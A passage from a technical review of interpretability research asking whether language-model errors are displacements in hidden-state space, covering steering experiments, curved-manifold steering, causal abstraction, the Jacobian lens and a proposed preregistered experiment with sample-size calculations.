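Liu recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer. A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always choosing the larger class. The abstract reports the 71.6 per cent as balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), but the body reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent. For repair, it matters more whether a probe can distinguish overthinking from correct answers, and on that comparison a probe reached 81.5 per cent.

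For each type of failure, Liu computed the vector from the average failure state to the average correct state and added it to the model's internal state as the model answered 1,273 new questions. At a typical strength, the added vector was about 17 per cent as long as the state. Liu tested 29 settings of this fixed steering, then tried erasing a direction and training a small network to choose the vector to add.

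| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of failure, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors from states at the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Direction that separates correct answers from overthinking | +1.5 |
| Direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
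| Push chosen by a small trained network | +2.8 |

No fixed steering intervention reliably improved accuracy. For the single-layer vectors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Taking the majority of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so the model could produce correct answers to some of the questions it had missed. The upper end of the steering interval is about a third of that gain. Steering was strong enough to change between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers in three conditions where Liu kept the full text.

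Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by less than one point. On 300 science and mathematics questions, the vectors for each type of failure made no difference to accuracy, and the shared direction lowered it by 7 points.

The result for the shared direction is the strongest evidence against the view that errors are a shift along one line. Liu found that 88 per cent of the average failure vector, measured by squared length, lay along a common direction from incorrect to correct answers. Pushing states toward the correct end should have helped if errors were shifts along that direction, but it caused the largest loss.

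Liu proposes that the failure signal shares directions with computation the model needs for the task, so pushing the state along them disturbs both. As evidence from erasure, removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points in a smaller test. But erasure sets the component along a direction to zero, which may be far from its usual value. For example, if correct states average 5 along the direction and failing states average 4, erasure puts both at 0. Removing a random direction is a milder change because the state usually has only a small component along it, so the control doesn't rule out that the size of the change caused the drop in accuracy.

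As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer refusals. On 50 borderline requests, the model refused four without steering and nine with the most effective steering. Liu suggests that refusal can be steered because its direction is almost entirely separate from the shared failure direction. Its "specificity" is 0.999, against 0.119 for the failures. But in a space with 4,096 dimensions, almost any unrelated vector would score close to 1. The control shows that the code can change behaviour, but not that specificity predicts what steering can do.

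Timing may also explain the failure. Most of the vectors came from the last token of a finished answer, when the text already contained the mistake, so they may reflect its consequences rather than its cause. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, detected overthinking with only 54.4 per cent balanced accuracy. A vector from that position would contain little information about an error that develops later.

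The exception is the trained network, which learned to move overthinking states toward the average correct state and computes a separate shift for each hidden state. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.025). The gain needs replication because the unsteered model scored 66.8 per cent in this comparison and 68.9 per cent in another, a difference almost as large as the gain.

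### Which errors respond to a push

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for errors in mathematical reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they trained a probe that predicted whether a solution by Qwen2.5-3B was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95. Reducing or reversing the part of the state along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points in two models, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". One result is less clear, because subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent on problems that the 7B model sometimes solved. Those percentages match 5 and 7 successes out of 15, so the gain may be only two problems.

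Smaller studies also found that signals of correctness that can be read from a model's internal state work poorly as steering directions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests seven ways of choosing the steering vector, and all of them changed the outputs, but not as intended. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports no dependable gain from steering in models that write code.

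Steering may work better when the push depends on the current state. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, calculate how a small change to each hidden state would affect a confidence score, then move the state in the direction that raises the score. They report fewer errors across a range of reasoning tasks. Since the push is chosen to raise confidence, not accuracy, it could also make a model more certain of a wrong answer.

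A fixed push worked much better on web agents' errors. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on a live web page. In 32.6 per cent of steps, the model chose an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of these errors but made 7 per cent of valid actions invalid. If those rates held for all steps, the share of invalid actions would fall from 32.6 to about 10 per cent.

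The prompt already lists the valid actions, so the push may only need to make the model rely on that list instead of its own plan. This single change in behaviour, like switching between refusing and answering, can help on every page, whereas each medical question requires a different chain of reasoning. But even in web agents, the direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

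### Whether a straight push fails because the space is curved

Defenders of the displacement view can reply that steering fails because it moves states in a straight line, while meaningful states lie along a curve. The days of the week are the standard example. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each day, they averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all questions with that answer. The seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an article about this work, attributes the loop to the training text, where "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days.

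Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°. The midpoint of the arc between them falls halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, and its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them.

Curvature also makes fixed vectors unreliable. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point at 136°, which is well outside the circle and on the Wednesday side of Thursday, so the day moves backward instead of forward. If errors had a similar geometry, one correction vector could help on some questions and hurt on others.

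Wurgaft and colleagues built their curved path by reducing the states to 64 dimensions and fitting a smooth curve through the seven averages. To steer from Monday to Thursday, they moved along the curve in even steps, replacing the model's state with each point in turn. For comparison, they did the same along the straight line between the Monday and Thursday averages. On the curved path, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and words other than weekdays sometimes became more probable than any single day.

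To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs were from it along each path. For two probability distributions *p* and *q*, the distance is

−log (sum over answers of √(*p* × *q*))

which is zero when the distributions are identical. Lower totals mean that the outputs stayed closer to normal ones.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
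|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight path's total was on average 2.8 times the curved path's. But both paths begin and end at the same two averages, so the route would not matter if a researcher wanted to replace the state for a wrong answer with the state for the right one. The model receives only the final state. Curved steering helps when the target is an intermediate value or when a partial push needs to stay close to normal states.

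In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the same mean and spread as the list. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 and kept its standard deviation at 100, the hidden states traced a curve.

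They then tried to change the predicted mean from 300 to 500. To move the state in a straight line, they added half the vector from the average state for 300 to the average state for 700. This moved the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. When they followed a curve fitted through the average states for intermediate values, the spread stayed close to 100. A second curved method, based on probe directions, preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

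Wide predictions also occur without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight push may therefore produce something like the uncertainty the model normally shows when the evidence changes, but without a change in the evidence.

Neither study corrected a factual error. In both, the researchers chose a target and moved the model's output toward it, whether or not the original output was right. Both studies also used concepts with a known order, and it is unclear what sequence of intermediate values would connect "Sydney" to "Canberra", or a failed diagnosis to a correct one. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested more abstract concepts or outputs longer than the next token.

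The results explain how a fixed vector could fail even if every error were a displacement. The modest gain from Liu's trained network is consistent with this, since the shift it applied varied with the internal state. But the network was not designed to follow a curve, and the gain could have other causes.

### What a successful push shows

If a push changes the model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the push was sufficient to change the answer in that state. This doesn't show that the model made the mistake because it lacked that push. As in the earlier Canberra example, the push may have outweighed a strong competitor. The same caution applies to Ruscio and Thompson's edits.

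Turning a right answer into a wrong one has a similar limitation, because the intervention can make a model fail in ways it normally doesn't. Aghzal and colleagues multiplied the output of one feedforward block by ten, and a valid action became a meaningless string that began "VA R-1000000000". The agent's natural errors were sensible phrases for things that weren't on the page, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The intervention therefore probably caused the invalid action by a different mechanism from the one behind the natural errors.

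Failed repairs are ambiguous too. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or acted after the mistake was already in the text, which also makes Akarlar's repairs hard to interpret. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues mixed equal parts of the states from a correct solution and a new attempt at the same problem, and the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65 per cent to zero. They take this as strong evidence that the error signal isn't causal, but the two solutions contained different words at each position, so mixing their states could produce nonsense whether or not the signal is causal.

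The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends controls that use matched statements with reversed labels, paraphrases that preserve the fact, and random pushes of the same size. These controls can show that an effect is specific to a direction and doesn't depend on wording, but they don't show that the direction caused the original error.

### Dormant pathways and inflated effects

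Copying only part of a hidden state from one run to another can activate a connection that the model doesn't normally use, even though it seems more precise than adding a vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a small network. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

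Suppose a researcher runs the network with *x* = 1 and copies in part of the state from a run with *x* = 3. The two states are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), so they differ by (2, 0, 2). The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal between the first two units is (1, 1, 0). Adding it gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the researcher had copied the third unit. The patch used a difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores *x* along that diagonal and uses it to compute the output.

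Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the patch. In this example, that leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. They also suggest checking how much the connected part varies in normal use. The same test matters for errors because patching a direction might repair an answer through a pathway that played no part in the mistake.

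Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation for one of the language-model cases. The broader problem they identify is that copying a learned part of a state often changes the output more than copying the whole state. In one published study of sentiment, copying the whole state scored 100 per cent and copying a single learned direction scored 109.8 per cent.

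Copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it, because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, and some of them can be negative. Suppose a failing run ends at (0, 1) and a successful run at (3, 2), using the coordinates of the Canberra example. Copying the whole state raises the lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney" from −1 to 1, a change of 2. Copying only the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and raises the lead by 3, because it leaves out the second coordinate, which would have lowered the lead by 1.

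A direction trained to make the target answer as probable as possible can repair an error more strongly than the complete internal state from a correct run. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of this excess disappeared in 14 models. The stronger repair is therefore not better evidence of what went wrong.

### Drift along a persona direction

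Some displacement claims concern a model's behavior rather than its factual accuracy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default character of chat models, the helpful assistant, to a direction in representation space. A model can move away from the assistant end of this direction when a user deliberately prompts it to, or gradually during some ordinary conversations. Limiting this movement changed the models' behavior.

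The claim that a model drifts from its assistant persona has a clearer reference point than most accounts of factual error. Researchers can record where a model's internal states normally lie when it acts as an assistant, then measure how far they move during a conversation. When a model gets Australia's capital wrong, by contrast, researchers have to guess where its state should have been. Because the same persona suits many different questions, moving states back along one direction could also help throughout a conversation. This intervention can change only the states that leave the normal range, whereas a fixed shift changes all of them.

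*PersonaManifold* (2026) finds that the path between some pairs of personas is strongly curved, and that a straight path between them passes through internal states that produce incoherent behaviour. For other pairs, the curved and straight paths nearly coincide, and following the curve gives no advantage.

The persona result shows that moving a displaced state back toward its normal position can change behaviour, but it offers little support for a similar account of factual errors. A model can answer either "Canberra" or "Sydney" while acting as a helpful assistant, so its position on the axis need not differ between the two. Even for conduct, changing a reply by limiting drift doesn't establish that drift was the only cause of the original behaviour.

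## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

The success or failure of a repair favours one account only if the rival accounts predicted a different result. The table lists what seven accounts predict for the same four observations. Some entries are inferred from an account's proposed mechanism because its proponents have not stated a prediction. Entries with the same letter stand for the same prediction.

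| Account | State before a wrong answer to a known fact | State before a wrong answer to an unlearned fact | One push or a sustained one | Errors that researchers can name in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | A fixed vector away from the correct state | The same vector away | One push is enough (c) | Only after the model reads the question (d) |
| Path or basin | In a basin that leads to the wrong answer | Near a default centre, or far from every stored fact (b) | A small single push fades, but a sustained one can work | Only after the model reads the question (d) |
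| Region | Outside the region of sound states, or near its edge | Far from every stored fact (b) | One push is enough (c) | Only after the model reads the question (d) |
| Overlap | Right content present, but something else scores higher (a) | No prediction | The push must lower the misread feature wherever layers read it | Combinations of overlapping features |
| Answer missing | Does not apply | No trace of the answer, which is compatible with (b) | Neither works unless it supplies the answer | Facts that are rare in the training text |
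| Answer held back | Subject marked as unfamiliar | Subject marked as familiar | Either one can switch between answering and abstaining | Rare facts about familiar subjects |
| Answer outvoted | Right content present, but something else scores higher (a) | No prediction | One push is enough for the first token (c) | Questions with a common wrong answer |

Reading the model's state before an error therefore can't always separate the accounts. If "Canberra" has some support and "Sydney" has more, the cause could be feature overlap or ordinary competition between the two answers. The last column separates more of the accounts, because feature angles, training frequency and subject familiarity predict different likely errors before the model is given any question.

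### Testing a hypothesis about an internal variable

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers match parts of the network's state to the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The usual change is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable in one run the value it had in another.

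The following example simplifies one by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and must say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: both match, or both differ. It has four hidden units:

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

It adds up the first two units, adds up the last two, and answers "yes" if the totals are equal. The hypothesis is that the first two units together store one variable, whether the first pair matches. To test this, we copy those two units from a source run into a base run.

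| Run | Input | Hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Base with the first two units from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes |

In the base run, the first pair matches and the second differs, so the model answers "no". Changing the first pair's variable to "differs" should make the pairs alike and the answer "yes", and the model does then answer "yes". The source run also answered "no", so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer.

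A wrong hypothesis fails the same test. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first unit alone stores the variable. With the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair still differs, but the first unit is 0. Copying only that unit leaves the base run unchanged, so the network outputs "no" where the hypothesis predicts "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

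In a language model, the base question could be "What is the capital of the country whose largest city is Sydney?" and the source question "What is the currency of the country whose largest city is Yangon?" If researchers have found the variable for the country, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the model answer "Naypyidaw", which neither question produces by itself.

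Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, no group of units corresponded to the variable, but rotating the layer's space revealed it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is represented.

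This method can give "displacement" a definite meaning. If the model answers "Wellington" when asked for the capital of Sydney's country, and its country variable holds the value for New Zealand, we know the variable should have held the value for Australia. Geiger and colleagues describe such cases as misrepresentation, but they note that a second algorithm, identical except that it treats Sydney as a city in New Zealand, would match the network perfectly. Calling the state wrong therefore requires a reason to prefer the first algorithm, which is simpler but which the network follows only approximately.

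### The non-linear representation dilemma

Rotating the space before the swap gives researchers more freedom to find a match, and more flexible maps give them still more. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map only has to be reversible within each layer, researchers can match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task.

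The argument relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, so the map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the state and attaches whatever value the algorithm would have computed. The second is that at every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden state, so after any swap the map can select a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

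Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences that introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ended with one giving something to the other. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, swaps gave the predicted name every time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Swaps were less reliable in the two smallest models after training. With an equally flexible map, a researcher could find a variable for "displaced from the truth" in a network that has learned nothing about truth.

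Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. This restriction still allows some curved features, since a rotation can isolate the plane containing a circle of weekdays. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps are the right choice.

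Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard. The flexible map scored low when the test sentences shared no names with the sentences used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map gives control over a network, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. A study of errors should therefore fit a linear map on some subjects, test it on others, and repeat the search on a network with random weights, which serves as a control task.

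### Kelly's asymmetry test

Interchange interventions test what a state represents, but basin accounts also make a claim about how hard it is to leave. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to measure this for modes of behaviour such as refusal or verbosity, but reports no results. A probe measures how strongly the model is in a mode. The researcher then finds the smallest push that moves this reading across a fixed threshold in each direction, and computes

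*A* = smallest push out of the mode / smallest push into the mode

Kelly compares four explanations for why a mode persists. If it persists only because the preceding text makes more of the same likely, *A* should be about 1. Training that rewarded a mode, as with refusal, would raise *A* for that mode but not for neutral ones such as verbosity. If the model's own words reinforce a mode, *A* could exceed 1 for any mode, but the model should leave it gradually as the push increases. If modes are basins, *A* should exceed 1 for both trained and neutral modes, and the model should leave suddenly, with small pushes doing very little until a slightly larger one ends the mode.

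The ratio alone is weak evidence because it depends on the threshold. Suppose the probe reads 0.2 outside the mode and 0.9 inside it, the threshold is 0.5, and the reading changes in proportion to the push. Entry then requires a change of 0.3 and exit a change of 0.4, so *A* is 1.33 even without a basin. A sudden exit isn't conclusive either, because a small change in the logits can switch the next word, which then affects every later state.

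Kelly considers path dependence the strongest evidence for a basin. A path-dependent model that reached the same state by two routes would be harder to move after one than after the other. A test in a transformer would need identical text on both routes, so that any difference came from the keys and values stored for earlier tokens.

Applying the ratio to factual errors requires two specific answers, such as "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon", because a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones. Kelly also cites experiments in which large models drifted off task under steering, then recovered while the steering continued. A basin would explain the recovery, but so would the influence of the original request, which was still in the text.

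### Reading intermediate steps

Researchers must find the country variable before they can do the swap in the Sydney example. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes the Jacobian lens, a way to read such intermediate content without training a probe for each concept. The lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

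For one prompt, the Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final state changes when each coordinate of an earlier state changes slightly. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix *J* for each layer. The lens then gives

word scores = softmax(unembedding × normalised *Jh*)

Replacing *J* with the identity matrix would give the logit lens. The averaging is meant to keep a state's general tendency to bring up a word and remove what is specific to how one prompt uses that state.

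Each word also gets a direction at each layer, so researchers can swap two concepts. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap gives it 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

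Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which is evidence against the worry that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". The researchers also built separate vectors for the intermediate concepts and split each into a part that a few lens directions could reconstruct and a remainder. The reconstructed part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed 61 per cent of answers as predicted, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder.

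For a wrong answer such as "Wellington", the lens could show whether "Australia" or "New Zealand" was active at the intermediate step. It may be less useful for one-step facts. Suppressing the strongest lens directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but barely affected multiple-choice questions that models can answer by recall. The lens also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it could miss a concept whose name takes several tokens.

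A blank reading from the Jacobian lens doesn't prove that a concept is absent. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently in later computation, so it may miss a concept that later layers don't amplify. Not all results carry over to other architectures, either. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that, in models that pass states through the same layers repeatedly, concepts the models were asked to think about ranked no higher than matched alternatives.

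### A proposed experiment

One experiment could test most of the table on a model whose weights and training text are public, such as OLMo. The model would generate its own answers to short factual questions, always choosing the most probable next token so that each wording of a question gets only one answer.

The researchers would ask every question the model got wrong again in ten other wordings, without hints. They would call an error recoverable if at least five of the ten answers were right, and unrecovered if none were. They would set aside questions with one to four right answers because some of these would be lucky guesses. A model with a one in ten chance of guessing right each time would get three or more of the ten right 7 per cent of the time, but five or more only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

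Some unrecovered facts might still be stored, as with Kim and colleagues' confabulations, so the experiment also needs a group of facts that the model certainly hasn't learned. Following Liang and colleagues, researchers could invent facts, teach the model half of them through an adapter, and ask about the other half.

The researchers would use half of the ordinary questions to choose the layer, the directions and the size of the push, and would publish these choices with each account's predictions before running the model on the other half. They would also rank the second half in advance by likely error, in three ways: by feature angles, as in Adversarial Concept Search; by how rarely the fact appears in the training text; and by the popularity of the subject.

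The pushes would act on the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, and would all have the same length. They would use these directions:

- **Shift:** the average state before right answers minus the average state before wrong ones.
- **Region:** from the current state toward the nearest states that led to right answers.
- **Overlap:** a direction that lowers the reading of the overlapping concept but leaves the reading of the correct one unchanged.
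- **Outvoted:** the Jacobian lens direction for the right answer, such as "Canberra", compared with the direction for another wrong answer of the same type, such as "Melbourne".
- **Held back:** the familiarity direction, scored by whether the model answers or abstains.
- **Random:** the difference between the states for two unrelated questions, which is a stricter control than a vector drawn at random from the whole space.

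For recoverable errors, the researchers would also push the model's internal state toward the state produced by a wording that worked. If even this push repaired no errors, they would have chosen the wrong layer or push size, and they could conclude little from the failure of the other pushes.

To test for basins, experimenters would repeat each push at every token of the answer, once at full strength and once with the original amount divided among the tokens. Without the divided version, a sustained push might work better only because it was larger in total. The experimenters would also record whether the gap between pushed and unpushed runs shrank from layer to layer. Scorers who didn't know which push the model had received would judge the full answers, count abstentions separately, and check how many right answers the same pushes made wrong.

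Suppose a random push repairs 10 per cent of recoverable errors, and the researchers want to detect a direction that repairs 20 per cent. There are four main comparisons: shift, region and overlap against random, and "Canberra" against "Melbourne". To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent, each comparison gets a limit of 1.25 per cent, which corresponds to a *z* value of 2.50. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference adds 0.84. The number of recoverable errors needed is

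*n* = (2.50 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 280

This treats the conditions as separate groups. Using the same errors in every condition would usually reduce the number needed. If 4 per cent of questions produce a recoverable error, the lowest rate in Ruscio and Thompson's comparison of question formats, finding 280 errors would require 7,000 test questions, plus another 7,000 for choosing the settings. A pilot should check that rate, since the five-in-ten rule is stricter than theirs. The unrecovered and untaught groups would each need 280 errors too, but these would be easier to find.

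| Account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Shift | The shared direction repairs no more recoverable errors than random pushes do |
| Path or basin | Small pushes persist as well in wrong runs as in right ones, and dividing a push among tokens makes no difference |
| Region | Before wrong answers, states are no farther from the sound region than they are before right answers on the same subject |
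| Overlap | Feature angles predict errors no better than the popularity of the subject does |
| Answer missing | A push that doesn't contain the answer repairs unrecovered errors more often than errors about untaught facts |
| Answer held back | The familiarity direction doesn't change how often the model abstains |
| Answer outvoted | The "Melbourne" push produces "Melbourne" as often as the "Canberra" push produces "Canberra" |

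With 280 errors, a null result would make a 10-point improvement unlikely but would not rule out a smaller one. The researchers should report the recoverable, unrecovered and untaught groups separately. If a push repaired 20 per cent of recoverable errors and none of the others, and recoverable errors made up a tenth of the total, the pooled repair rate would be only 2 per cent.
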